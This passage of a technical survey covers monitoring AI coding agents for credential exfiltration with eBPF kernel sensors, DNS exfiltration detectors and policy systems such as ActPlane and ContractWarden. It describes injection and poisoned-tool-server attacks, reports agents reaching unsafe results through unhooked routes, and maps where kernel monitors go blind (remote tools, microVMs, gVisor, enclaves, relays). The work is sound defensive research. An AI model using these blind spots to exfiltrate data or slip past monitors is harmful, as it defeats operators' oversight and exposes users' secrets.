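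The claim of detection comes from the company that sells Harden-Runner, but a copy of GitHub's advisory on Ecosyste.ms repeats the claim and names the same host. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reports that the secrets went to the workflow logs.

The detection was still useful, because blocking the download would have stopped the script from running. But it depended on how specific the baseline was. Many builds fetch ordinary files from other hosts under githubusercontent.com, and a rule that permitted the whole domain would have let this download through. StepSecurity's *Harden Runner* now lists a separate check for programs that read the build process's memory. This check doesn't depend on the destination.

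### Separating the phases of a job

A compromised program may have a legitimate need for the network. *Detecting Compromised CI with eBPF and Cilium Tetragon* (Rice, 2026) gives the example of Trivy, a security scanner that downloads a database of known vulnerabilities. A compromised version of Trivy sent out credentials, so a rule that simply permitted Trivy to connect would not have helped.

Rice solves this by running Trivy in two phases. First, Trivy downloads its database. It then scans the code using the saved copy, while Tetragon, an eBPF tool that can report or stop activity, monitors network access. Trivy needs no connection during the scan, so any connection is suspicious, whatever its destination.

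An operator could do the same with process 4112 by downloading the build's dependencies first and then running the build script without network access. This would stop both the upload to uploads.example.net and the post to GitHub. It works only if the operator can separate the steps in advance, which is difficult when an agent chooses them as it goes.

### Volume and rate

A volume rule reports a process or container that sends more data than expected. It needs only the packet hook's byte counts, so it works even if the sensor can't read the messages. It can reveal the bulk copying of a customer database, but it can miss stolen credentials because they are small. Process 4112 sent 1,794 bytes in all, so a limit of 10 MB per session would allow more than 5,000 such uploads. The rule would miss the post to GitHub for the same reason.

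Ordinary work that sends a lot of data can cause false alarms. The harness resends the conversation with each model request, so 100 requests averaging 200 KB add up to 20 MB. Pushing a repository or uploading a finished program can also send far more data than it receives. An operator therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of destination, with a high limit for the model provider.

### Matching secrets in the plaintext

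With plaintext capture, a sensor can search outgoing messages for protected data, either by looking for the typical format of an access key or by comparing the message with known secrets. This method is the most likely to detect the post to GitHub, because the credentials appear in the request whatever the destination. The request path also shows which repository receives the issue.

A match shows that the data is protected, but not that the recipient is unauthorized. The harness's own key appears in the header of every model request, and a program that uploads a package has to authenticate to the registry. The rule must therefore list which recipients may receive each secret. Planted fake credentials avoid much of this ambiguity because no task needs them, so any request containing one deserves attention.

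Detectors often miss matches because the data is encoded. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns that the exposed secrets may have been encoded twice in base64. Base64 represents every three bytes as four characters, so the 412-byte file becomes 552 characters after one pass and 736 after two, and none of the original key formats remain visible. A detector can decode base64 and search again, but it can't search data that a program has encrypted or traffic from a TLS library that has no probe.

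### A sensitive read followed by a send

A sensor that can't read the message can still mark process 4112 when it reads the credentials file, then report a violation if a marked process connects to an outside address. This method needs a list of protected files and a way to carry the mark to other processes, such as the provenance labels described earlier.

The label rules in *ActPlane* cover this case. If a process reads `.env`, a file where projects often keep credentials, it acquires a label. A rule can then block the process when it connects to an external server. Zheng and colleagues classified 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 popular repositories and found that 16% were of this general kind, depending on the order of several events or on the flow of data between them.

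*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) presents BPFENCE, a compiler that turns such rules into finite-state monitors. A monitor for the example would have two states, "has not read the file" and "has read the file", and would refuse `connect` only in the second. The compiler distinguishes events that the kernel can prevent from those it can only observe, and rejects policies that the kernel could not enforce. The paper proves that each monitor implements its policy correctly, but the proof can't show that the policy describes exfiltration.

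The rule's main weakness is that it does not track data within a process. A program that reads the credentials and then sends only a version number produces the same events as process 4112. Git may read a stored password and use it to push code, as intended. Without exceptions, the rule would flag all of these. An exception for GitHub removes many false alarms, but it also permits the post to api.github.com.

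A rule that checks only `connect` can also miss exfiltration when a process connects before it reads the file, because the check runs before the read. To catch this, the sensor also needs a hook on sending.

### Data inside DNS queries

The methods so far assume that data leaves in the body of a message. Data can also leave in the name that a program looks up, because the lookup reaches the domain's DNS server even if the program never connects. Whoever registers a domain can run that server and read any text placed before the domain in the name.

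Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai (2017), in *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol*, grouped queries by registered domain and calculated six features for each domain:

- the entropy of the characters in its names;
- the proportion of queries that ask for an ordinary IP address;
- the proportion of queries that are unique;
- the number of unique queries;
- the average length of a query;
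- the share of each name taken up by its longest English word.

Entropy measures how evenly the characters are distributed. It is

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the proportion of characters that are x. Encoded data usually has higher entropy than readable words. The researchers trained an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that learns from legitimate traffic alone, on these features.

Researchers tested a detector on a week of Akamai's DNS logs, which contained up to 47 million queries an hour, after adding simulated traffic from two tunneling tools and two malware families. With false positives limited to one domain in 50,000, the detector found all four tools and malware families. Over six days it wrongly flagged 18 domains, mostly belonging to services that put data into DNS names for legitimate reasons, such as antivirus lookups.

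This approach suits continuous activity. With the paper's example settings, the detector collects data every 15 minutes and examines the last six hours. One simulated malware family, classed as low-throughput, still sent about three queries a second, or more than 10,000 an hour. Sending a single credentials file would take only a handful of queries.

Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai (2023), in *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention*, addressed the delay. Their method keeps a running estimate of the information sent to each domain,

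I(d) = Σ I(d, s),

where the sum covers each distinct subdomain s once, so repeated queries don't add to it. An alert follows when I(d) exceeds a threshold. The method uses a fixed amount of memory and can process over 600,000 queries a second. It detected transfers as slow as 0.7 bytes per second, with a false-positive alert rate below 0.004. Allowlists of reputable domains handle some of the remaining errors. At 0.7 bytes per second, an hour of queries carries about 2,500 bytes, six times the size of the credentials file, so one small file might stay below the threshold.

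The more recent *Improving DNS Exfiltration Detection via Transformer Pretraining* (2026) applies the kind of neural network behind language models to the task. A better classifier doesn't help if DNS over HTTPS hides the names, and *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) notes that attackers have used DNS over HTTPS in real campaigns. A sensor with the right TLS probe may still recover the names. It can also identify the process that sent the queries, whereas a DNS server usually has only the client's address. kntrl can restrict programs to approved DNS servers.

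In both versions of the example, process 4112 looks up one ordinary name and sends the file elsewhere, so these detectors would probably find nothing unusual.

### The base rate

An operator can combine these methods, but even a low error rate produces many false alarms because most sessions are harmless. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 involve exfiltration. A detector that finds 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones a day.

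Precision is the proportion of alerts that are correct:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the proportion of malicious sessions, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here it is 9 / 108.9, or about 8%. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would spend nine hours a day on them, and one malicious session would still go unnoticed.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
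|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

If a second detector had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, requiring both to agree would leave about 8 true alerts and 1 false one. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a session that installs an unusual package may contact a new server, send more data than normal and read a credentials file, all for legitimate reasons.

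The figure of 10 malicious sessions is an assumption. If there were only one malicious session a day, the 1% detector's precision would fall to about 0.9%. A published detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and a realistic mix of malicious and benign sessions.

### From an alert to a refusal

An alert that arrives after the upload can only limit the damage, for example by prompting someone to replace the stolen credentials. To prevent the upload, an eBPF program must run at a hook where the kernel can still refuse the operation, such as the security-module and cgroup hooks for `connect`.

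ActPlane offers three responses to a violation. `notify` informs the agent and lets the operation continue. `block` refuses the system call before it takes effect, so the agent can try something else. `kill` ends the process after the operation, which prevents it from trying another route. If the rule is about sending data, `kill` may come after the first message has left. Rice's Tetragon demonstration kills the process earlier, when `curl` starts to connect and before it can send the request containing the secret. That rule applies to every use of `curl` but wouldn't affect process 4112, which runs Python.

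ActPlane lets the agent write some of its own rules, because the agent has information about the project, such as which command runs the tests. A trusted process loads higher-priority rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions but not weaken those rules. When the agent violates a rule, ActPlane sends it an explanation, such as an instruction to run the tests before committing.

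Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules on 190 recorded sequences of agent actions, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected the violation and got the agent to comply in 86 cases, compared with 38 to 44 for three systems that examined individual tool calls. It also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, 17 of them because the rule was too broad. When the same kernel checks ran without giving the agent an explanation, the agent complied in only 27 cases, and only one compliant sequence failed. The number of errors seems to depend on how the agent reacts as well as on the kernel checks.

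These results are weak evidence about exfiltration, because network operations made up less than 1% of the operations that the full set of translated rules targeted. A second, more relevant test used 361 workplace tasks that involved unsafe actions, including sending out credentials. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped it in 78 of those 106 tasks (74%).

Some of the 28 failures involved uploads or database changes inside a service's container. The rules covered the intended action, but the agent reached the same result by a route without a hook. Another language model wrote the rules from the task descriptions, which often stated the unsafe action. A real deployment may lack that advantage, because an instruction injected through a web page would not appear in the task description.

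*ContractWarden* leaves the authorization to a person. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, define a contract as a function

Γ: R → {allow, deny, no_egress},

which assigns one of three settings to every file or directory in a declared set R. A model may suggest the settings, but a person confirms each one. `deny` refuses access, while `no_egress` permits reading but prohibits any process influenced by the file from using the network. The task's process waits behind a gate until the contract is in place, so no code can run before the rules apply.

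If the credentials file is set to `no_egress`, process 4112 can read it but cannot then contact uploads.example.net or api.github.com. ContractWarden runs its checks when a process creates a socket, connects and sends data, so it also covers a connection that was open before the read.

Cui and colleagues ran ContractWarden through 19 security tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs succeeded. Repeating a fixed scenario mainly shows that the result is stable, so the evidence is closer to 19 successes than to 570. ActPlane fully passed only 9 of the 19 tests, partly because it has no check at the moment of sending. However, the tests were based on ContractWarden's own goals, and ActPlane ran each test only once.

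On programs that did little except open and read files, ContractWarden added 12 to 13% to the running time in a virtual machine and 36 to 62% on a physical machine. ActPlane added 33 to 61% in the virtual machine and 137 to 179% on the physical one. These overheads are much higher than ActPlane's overhead on agent work because these programs spent nearly all their time on file operations.

ContractWarden's strictness also blocks legitimate work. It has no list of permitted destinations, so a process that reads a password from a `no_egress` file can't use it to log in anywhere. Ordinary programs can't remove the restriction. The restriction also spreads through pipes, so a harness that reads the build script's output would probably become restricted too and lose its connection to the model. Cui and colleagues did not test a realistic agent workload, and they say a trusted mechanism for lifting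 the restriction is still needed.

A false alert takes up an analyst's time, but wrongly refusing a connection can end a build or a long agent session. In the workplace test, ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent did nothing unsafe when running without it. At that rate, the company with 10,000 sessions a day would have about 1,600 wrong interventions for every 7 correct ones. The test's tasks were close to unsafe actions, so ordinary work would probably trigger fewer. Rice recommends first running new rules in monitor mode, which records violations without stopping anything. Before letting a rule refuse connections, an operator can then count how many legitimate sessions it would have interrupted.

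## What kernel records show that application logs miss

Kernel monitoring is worth adding only if its records contain evidence that the application log lacks. Cui and colleagues pointed out that scripts, native binaries and child processes may leave no entry in that log. Two studies from 2026 measured the difference. King and colleagues compared how well detectors recognize attacks from each kind of record. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) counted how many of an agent's actions a security control can check from different positions.

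### Two records of each session

ACE, a collection by King and colleagues, has both kernel records and application logs for each of its 4,047 sessions. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, which could read and write files, run shell commands and fetch web pages. In about half of the sessions, it also used a tool server, a separate program that gives an agent more tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

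The sessions cover 17 threat models. In some, an attacker has altered the tool server. In others, a file, web page or memory file contains a hidden instruction, or the user asks for something harmful under a harmless pretext. Three threat models produced no successful attacks because the agent refused. In one of them, a web page contained an instruction to send data to an attacker's address. King and colleagues sorted the attacks into 12 mechanisms by the traces they leave.

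The application evidence is the tool server's list of its tools and the session's transcript, which contains the model's messages, tool calls and tool results. The kernel evidence is a log of 15 system calls that start programs, use files or use the network.

King and colleagues recorded this log with `strace`, not eBPF. `strace` pauses the process at each recorded call, so it doesn't lose events to a full ring buffer as an eBPF sensor can. An eBPF sensor with hooks on the same calls could collect the same evidence, but ACE does not test how many events it would miss or how much it would slow the agent. The detectors examined only finished sessions, so the results don't show whether they could stop an attack in progress.

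The study measures detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random malicious session M a higher score than a random benign session B, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s(M) > s(B)) + ½ P(s(M) = s(B)).

A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every malicious session above every benign one scores 1.

King and colleagues tested ten detectors. Two are ensembles of decision trees, two are neural networks pretrained on tabular data, three are versions of the language model Qwen3, and three are smaller language models that they fine-tuned on ACE. The first four use numerical features, such as how many times the session called `connect`, with 57 drawn from the kernel log and 29 from the application evidence. The language models read the transcript and a short summary of the kernel log. Each detector ran with the application evidence alone, the kernel evidence alone,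 and both.

### Which record reveals which attack

The next table gives the average AUROC of the ten detectors for six of the mechanisms. The training data included other attacks of the same kind.

| Attack mechanism | Application | Kernel | Both | Malicious sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent exfiltration through logging | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 244 |
| Tampering with an audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 | 11 |
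| Reading credentials | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 | 227 |
| Redirecting network traffic | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 | 37 |
| Injection through retrieved documents | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 | 53 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 | 29 |

The gap is largest for silent exfiltration through logging. An altered tool server does the work the user wants, but it also reads credentials and writes them to a log. Neither step appears in the transcript, so the application evidence is barely better than guessing. Process 4112's upload is also missing from the harness's log, which contains only the line about the build script. However, the distinctive step in these attacks is often a write to a local file, and only some of them then make a network request. The score of 0.976 therefore doesn't measure how well kernel records reveal unauthorized connections.

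Network redirection, in which the attacker chooses the address the data goes to, is closer to that question, but the kernel evidence has no clear advantage in detecting it. Kernel and application records score almost the same on their own, and the standard error for the application evidence is 0.109, far larger than the difference. Combining them raises the average to 0.871, but this is based on only 37 malicious and 43 other sessions. The weak kernel result is plausible because the number-based detectors count addresses without checking whether they are permitted, so sending the same data to a different server can leave every count unchanged. An operator with a list of permitted addresses could make that check.

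When an agent opens a credential file with one of its own tools, the read appears in both the kernel record and the transcript. Detection is still much better with both records than with either alone, probably because the transcript helps show whether the agent needed the file for its task.

Application logs give much stronger evidence than kernel logs of injection through retrieved documents, in which text planted in a reference document changes the agent's answer. The kernel log shows only an ordinary read, but the transcript contains both the planted text and the answer. Neither record alone is enough to detect preference manipulation, in which the attack steers the agent's choices.

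Adding kernel evidence to application evidence raised the average score across all 12 mechanisms. King and colleagues treat 0.75 as the minimum score for acceptable detection. Application evidence alone fell below that minimum for four mechanisms, and kernel evidence alone fell below it for two.

The list of tools that a server publishes is an even weaker basis for detection. King and colleagues ran Cisco's mcp-scanner, which searches such lists for suspicious phrases, on the sessions with tool servers. It flagged 15.9% of 731 attacks and 16.3% of the other sessions, so it did no better than chance. One reason is that 52 of the 82 malicious server modifications changed only the server's behavior, not its list of tools. Others worded the malicious instruction in ways that the scanner's patterns didn't match.

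### Attacks missing from the training data

A defender also needs to recognize attacks that nobody has labeled yet. King and colleagues tested this by grouping the 12 mechanisms into seven families, training each detector without one family, and testing it on that family. They repeated this for all seven families and averaged the scores. Instead of being trained, the Qwen3 models were given labeled examples from the other six families in their prompts.

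| Detector | Application | Kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN (pretrained on tables) | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-235B (with examples) | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fine-tuned) | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (fine-tuned) | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

All ten detectors did better with both records than with the application evidence alone, and the 95% interval for each difference was above zero. The advantage over the kernel evidence alone is less certain. Four detectors did better with the combination and one, Llama-3.1-8B, did better with the kernel evidence alone, all with intervals that excluded zero. The intervals for the other five included zero. King and colleagues suggest that Llama learned details of the training transcripts that did not carry over to new attacks.

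Llama's score of 0.922 with kernel evidence alone is the best on unseen attack families, but much of it depended on particular IP addresses and file names. The kernel log summary lists the addresses the session contacted and the paths it used under `/tmp`. When King and colleagues replaced most of these with placeholders and retrained the model, its score fell to 0.759, about the same as the 0.750 of XGBoost, which was never given them.

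The attacks in ACE could use only three address ranges that internet standards reserve for documentation, including the one that contains 203.0.113.20. This kept the experiments safe, but a model can learn to treat these addresses as a sign of an attack, and real attackers use ordinary ones. Replacing the addresses with placeholders also removed useful information, such as whether a destination was familiar, so the model might score higher than 0.759 with realistic addresses. A deployed detector would probably score between the two scores, though it could do worse on a network that differs from ACE's. In the experiments, all outside traffic went to a local server that accepted every connection, whereas real connections can fail.

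The labels also give the kernel evidence some advantage. A session counts as malicious only if an automatic check found the attack's effect in the recorded evidence, and for 70 of the 141 malicious modifications, this check used kernel records alone. Even an attack that is clear in the transcript does not count if the check missed its effect. King and colleagues excluded 396 sessions in which the agent used the altered tool or file but the check found no effect.

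Two further tests suggest that the labels do not explain the whole result. Counting the excluded sessions as attacks lowered the scores of the seven trained detectors by at most 0.045. King and colleagues also repeated the test on unseen families, limiting the malicious sessions to the 239 whose main effect appears in the application evidence. All three fine-tuned language models and both networks pretrained on tables still did better with the kernel evidence.

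Missing prompts could also bias the comparison. Only 2,871 of the 4,047 transcripts include the user's first request, which is some of the most useful information in an application-level log. In the sessions that include it, the kernel evidence still scored higher than the application evidence for all six language models.

AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, so it can make a detector look more practical than it is. The fine-tuned Llama model, tested on sessions with tool servers after training on similar attacks, found 98.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other sessions. At the company from the earlier example, where 10 of 10,000 daily sessions are malicious, that would produce about 10 true alerts and 260 false ones a day. A stricter threshold kept false alarms below 1% but reduced the share of attacks found to 82%.

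### Counts and the order of events

An agent's benign and malicious sessions mostly look alike in the kernel log. The median benign session called `connect` 29 times and the median malicious one 31 times, and both contacted 11 outside addresses. The difference is clearest among the most active 1% of sessions, where the benign ones made at least 259 `connect` calls and the malicious ones at least 93,907, presumably because some attacks try to exhaust the machine's resources. A rule based on the number of connections would easily catch those attacks but would be little help in detecting a single upload.

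In ACE, models that read the system calls in order did much worse than models that read totals. Four neural networks that used the raw events scored between 0.517 and 0.578 on unseen attack families, while BERT, an older language model, scored 0.836 after King and colleagues fine-tuned it on the short summary. The summary comes from the same events, so the networks' lower scores reflect what they could learn from a few thousand sessions, not a lack of information in the log. Giving a language model a summary of kernel records is probably better than giving it the full log. Qwen3 without examples also did better on average with the summary (0.669) than with the full log in order (0.583).

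The result does not undermine rules that explicitly use the order of events. For example, blocking a process from sending data after it has read a credentials file does not require learning that pattern from examples.

### Falco's default rules

Falco is a widely used open-source tool that compares system calls with a set of rules and raises an alert when a call matches one. It comes with about 100 rules, mostly for servers and containers. King and colleagues translated the rules that ACE's data could support and applied them to the `strace` logs.

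Every session, malicious or benign, triggered at least one rule. Used in the normal way, the rules would therefore have flagged every attack and every harmless session. King and colleagues also scored each session by the number of different rules it triggered. This gave an AUROC of 0.572, close to guessing, with values for individual attack families ranging from 0.42 to 0.78.

The rules fail because they treat an agent's ordinary behavior as suspicious. On a web server, an unexpected shell may indicate an intruder, but Claude Code starts one whenever the model runs a command. The rule about shells matched 99.3% of benign sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones. Claude Code also reads files such as `/etc/passwd`, which lists the machine's user accounts, and creates hidden temporary files.

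A few connection rules did a little better. The rule for unusual ports matched 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of benign ones. It is useful as one piece of evidence among several, but at a company with 10,000 sessions a day, it would still flag hundreds of harmless ones.

These results apply only to Falco's default rules. Sysdig, a security company whose products build on Falco, accepts that ordinary behavioral baselines do not work for agents, but it also describes Falco rules written specifically for coding agents. These rules look for events such as an unauthorized process using the agent's configuration files. King and colleagues did not test such rules.

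### A different model and harness

A detector trained on one agent might learn patterns specific to that agent's harness. King and colleagues therefore recorded another 592 sessions with Devstral 2, a model from Mistral, in a small harness of their own. They tested one detector from each group. The detectors' training data or examples came only from the original sessions but covered the same family of attack, so the test involved a new agent but not a new kind of attack.

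| Detector | Evidence | Average AUROC | AUROC for credential exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | Both | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Kernel | 0.849 | 0.605 |
| XGBoost | Both | 0.842 | 0.718 |
| TabPFN | Both | 0.662 | 0.418 |

Three of the four detectors kept an average above 0.75. TabPFN did not, and King and colleagues traced its failure mainly to the count of paths under `/tmp`. Claude Code stores temporary data there, so the count was above zero in every original session. The new harness keeps tool results in memory, and the count was zero in 57% of its sessions. TabPFN's training data contained no zeros, and the model gave them too much weight. A harness update could cause the same kind of failure, so operators should retest a trained detector after each one.

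For egress, the scores on credential exfiltration matter more than the averages. All four detectors scored below their average on it, three of them by more than 0.1, and Llama's kernel-only score was just 0.605. Qwen3-80B's score hardly fell, but its near-perfect results also call for caution. The new collection used only 13 malicious and seven benign scenarios, each repeated many times, so its 592 sessions have far less variety than their number suggests.

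### Which actions a control can check

ACE tests whether a detector can recognize an attack in a record. Toyoda and colleagues examined the prior question of whether an action passes a point where a control can evaluate it. They listed 15 action paths, or routes from a model's decision to its effect, such as an HTTP call to a tool server or a direct network connection. They then worked out which paths a control could check from each of eight placements, one of which was no control.

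| Placement | Paths always checked, out of 15 | Information available to the control |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls | 1 | Full text of the tool request |
| Gateway that handles all tool servers | 3 | Full text of the tool request |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session context |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, addresses and process history |

A gateway here is a proxy between the harness and its tool servers. The kernel covers 13 of the 15 paths, by far the most of any placement, and five of the 15 bypass every placement above it. Whether the kernel covers a 14th path depends on the hooks in use. The remaining path affects only the harness's memory, so no data leaves the process. Some paths are more common than others, so a kernel control may cover more or less than 87% of what an agent does.

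The 13 is also an upper limit from an analysis of the design. Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed set of 15 test actions to find out what real controls check. The actions do not correspond one to one with the 15 paths and exercised only four of them, so the results for the other 11 rest on the analysis alone.

In these runs, a program rather than a language model replayed the same actions through Pi, an open-source harness, so that every control was tested on identical behavior. Each run began only after the control had refused one forbidden action, which showed it was working. Tracee, an eBPF sensor, recorded what happened in the kernel, and the researchers compared its record with the control's own log. An action was "checked" if the control made a decision about it, "bypassed" if it took effect without one, and "prevented" if something else, such as a firewall, stopped it.

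The kernel control was ActPlane, which enforces label rules on agents. It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. The eight that bypassed it were all seven tool calls and one network action, which ActPlane's hooks did not cover. A kernel control checks only the actions its hooks reach, so a vendor's claim to monitor the kernel does not specify which actions its product covers. Toyoda and colleagues also found that ActPlane's eBPF programs loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

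A control that combined Pi's permission checks with a gateway had almost the opposite result, checking all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. This control and ActPlane would have checked 14 of the 15 actions between them, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together.

The outcomes were the same when another harness replaced Pi behind a gateway, and most placements gave identical counts on two types of processor. These results support the conclusion that placement, rather than a detail of one harness, determines the outcome. But "checked" means only that the control made a decision, which may have been wrong. The study does not measure how many attacks these controls would stop.

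### Coverage and meaning

The table of placements also shows that controls closer to the kernel cover more actions but get less meaningful information about each one. When the agent reads a credentials file with its file tool, the harness can log the tool's name, the path and the point in the conversation at which the model asked for it. A kernel hook records an `openat` call with the same path, along with the calling process and its parent. Toyoda and colleagues note that an eBPF sensor's record is noisy because the sensor cannot distinguish the agent's processes from unrelated ones on the same machine. A sensor that tracks process lineage avoids much of this noise.

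Several kinds of information start in the application:

- the user's request, which shows what the task called for;
- the text of documents and tool results that the model read, including any planted instructions;
- the tool descriptions that influenced the model's choice;
- any approval the user gave in the harness before a command ran.

For process 4112, this information could show whether the user had asked for the upload. An eBPF sensor with a suitable TLS probe can recover the first three when the harness sends them to the model. Zheng and colleagues use this method to link the agent's intent to its system calls. The approval is harder to recover because the harness may handle it locally and never send it.

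Makers of kernel tools are adding application records for the same reason. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes an experimental project from the Falco team that applies Falco-style policies to an agent's tool calls. The harness can then supply each call's name and purpose, while the kernel record covers the resulting processes.

Sysdig has found about seven processes in the kernel's record for every action that an agent writes in its log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. This is a vendor's claim from a product announcement that does not describe the agents, tasks or counting method. The ratio must depend heavily on the work. The median session in ACE made only seven `execve` calls, while compiling a large program can start thousands of processes from one command. Most of those processes are harmless, so the ratio does not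 measure how much dangerous activity a log omits.

In the same article, Sysdig's technology chief, Loris Degioanni, argues that a mismatch between what an agent reports and what it does is itself a detection. This works if the log contains a false statement, for example that a tool read one file when the kernel recorded another. It does not help with process 4112, because the line "build script finished, exit 0" is true but leaves out the upload. An operator could raise an alert for every process without its own log entry, but if Sysdig's figure is even roughly right, most processes would trigger one.

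## Activity outside the monitored process or kernel

An analyst who finds no record of an upload would like to conclude that no upload happened. The harness's log can't support that conclusion, since it omits process 4112's upload entirely. Kernel monitoring seems to support it. Zheng and colleagues argue that an agent's interactions "must traverse" stable boundaries, which are the kernel for operations on the machine and the network for exchanges with the model. They write that monitoring there leaves no system action unobserved. Applied to egress, the argument needs four premises:

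1. Every effect that the agent has on the outside world passes through the monitored kernel.
2. The sensor has a hook at every point where such an effect can leave.
3. The record identifies the party responsible.
4. The kernel and the sensor work correctly, and the agent cannot change them.

The premise about hooks is the easiest to fix when it fails. Toyoda and colleagues found that ActPlane's hooks missed eight of their 15 test actions, and a sensor can't read messages encrypted by a TLS library that has no probe. In both cases the activity is on the monitored machine, so a developer can add a hook. The other premises can fail even if the sensor has every possible hook.

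### Tools that run on other machines

Many model providers offer tools that run on their own servers, such as web search. The harness sends the conversation to the provider, the model generates a search query, and the provider's server runs the search before returning the response. The query may contain text from the conversation, and it travels from the provider's network to a search engine or website. The operator's kernel handles only the harness's connection to the provider, which every model request requires.

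Providers commonly list searches and results in the response, so a sensor that captures plaintext may still recover the query. That list is the provider's own account of what its server did, so it has the same weakness as an application-level log. Only the provider can record the network traffic of the search itself.

A remote tool server leaves more evidence because the harness connects to it directly. The sensor records the destination and, with a suitable probe, the whole request. If the request creates a support ticket containing the credentials file, the operator can read both the instruction and the file. If the server then emails the ticket to another company, only the server operator's records show it. Some model providers call remote tool servers on the harness's behalf, in which case the operator's machine never connects to the tool server.

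A cloud-hosted agent's harness runs in the cloud, and the kernel of the user's laptop handles only the session in which the user assigns the task. Canale and Soulis exclude such agents from their laptop detector and give the example of GitHub's cloud coding agent, which edits files and runs tests in a cloud environment. An organization that controls the cloud machine's kernel can install a sensor there. Otherwise, it depends on the service's logs.

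A host sensor can still help establish which local data a remote tool could have leaked. Data that starts on the monitored machine has to pass through its kernel to reach the provider or tool server. If the sensor captured every message on that connection, the operator can list the data that the provider or server received, but not where it went next. This doesn't work for a cloud agent whose repository and credentials are already in the cloud.

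### Virtual machines, user-space kernels and enclaves

An agent may run on the same computer as the monitor but under a different kernel, as it does in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts fast enough for each agent job to have its own. When a program inside the microVM calls `connect`, the microVM's own kernel handles the call, so the host's hook on `connect` does not run. If the microVM has a virtual network card, the host receives finished packets. A packet hook on the host can then record addresses, ports and sizes for the microVM as a whole, but it cannot identify which process inside sent the packets, because only the inner kernel tracks those processes.

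*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a microVM that has no network card and communicates with the host through a virtual socket. A daemon on the host opens every outgoing connection. Before it does, a separate program called a signer decides whether to allow the connection, and the signer adds each decision to a signed record. The record also covers commands that the host starts in the microVM and changes returned to the code repository.

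The record omits the processes that those commands start. For the build script, it would contain the connection to 203.0.113.20 and the command that launched the harness, but not the shell or process 4112. A sensor inside the microVM could record these processes. However, Ghosh assumes that an attacker controls everything there, including the inner kernel, so the host does not treat the microVM's data about itself as fact.

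gVisor gives a container a kernel that runs as an ordinary program in user space. This program, the Sentry, intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that runs agents this way. Opening a TCP connection took about 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, a small delay compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a model response.

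gVisor normally uses its own network code too, so a container's `connect` call does not reach the corresponding function in the host's kernel. A host sensor can still measure the container's packets. To learn which process inside sent them, the operator has to collect events from the Sentry, which can export records of the system calls it handles.

An enclave is a region of memory that the processor protects even from the host's kernel. Kariuki, Martin and Fetzer (2026) explain in *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* that uprobes fail there because Linux never places their breakpoints. Linux places a uprobe's breakpoint when a process maps a program file into memory, but enclave software copies its code into memory directly. The helper functions that eBPF programs use to read memory also fail silently on an enclave's protected memory. The sensor therefore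 can't read the plaintext, but it can still record the connection because the host handles the enclave's network traffic.

Kariuki and colleagues modified the Linux kernel to support probes and memory access for software inside an enclave. A probe in an enclave took about 2.8 microseconds, compared with 0.39 microseconds for their simplest probe on ordinary code. The method works only when the enclave is in debug mode. In production mode, the software inside the enclave has to produce its own record.

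| Where the work runs | What a host sensor still records | Who holds the missing record |
|---|---|---|
| Tool run by the model provider | The harness's connection to the provider, and its plaintext with a suitable probe | Model provider |
| Remote tool server | Connection to the server, and the request with a suitable probe | Operator of the tool server |
| Cloud-hosted agent | The user's session with the service | The service, or the organization if it controls the cloud machine |
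| MicroVM with a network card | Addresses, ports and sizes for the whole microVM | The microVM's kernel |
| MicroVM without a network card | Connections that the host's daemon opens | The daemon for its decisions; the microVM's kernel for processes |
| Container under gVisor | The container's packets | gVisor's Sentry |
| Enclave | Connections and ciphertext | The software inside the enclave |

### Relays on the same machine

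Even if one kernel handles all the traffic, its record of the final connection may identify an intermediary as the source. Suppose process 4112 uploads data through a local proxy, process 900, which forwards it to 203.0.113.20. The sensor correctly records one connection from 4112 to the proxy and another from 900 to the outside address. But process 900 started at boot and does not descend from the harness, so a monitor that keeps only records from the harness's descendants discards the one with the real destination.

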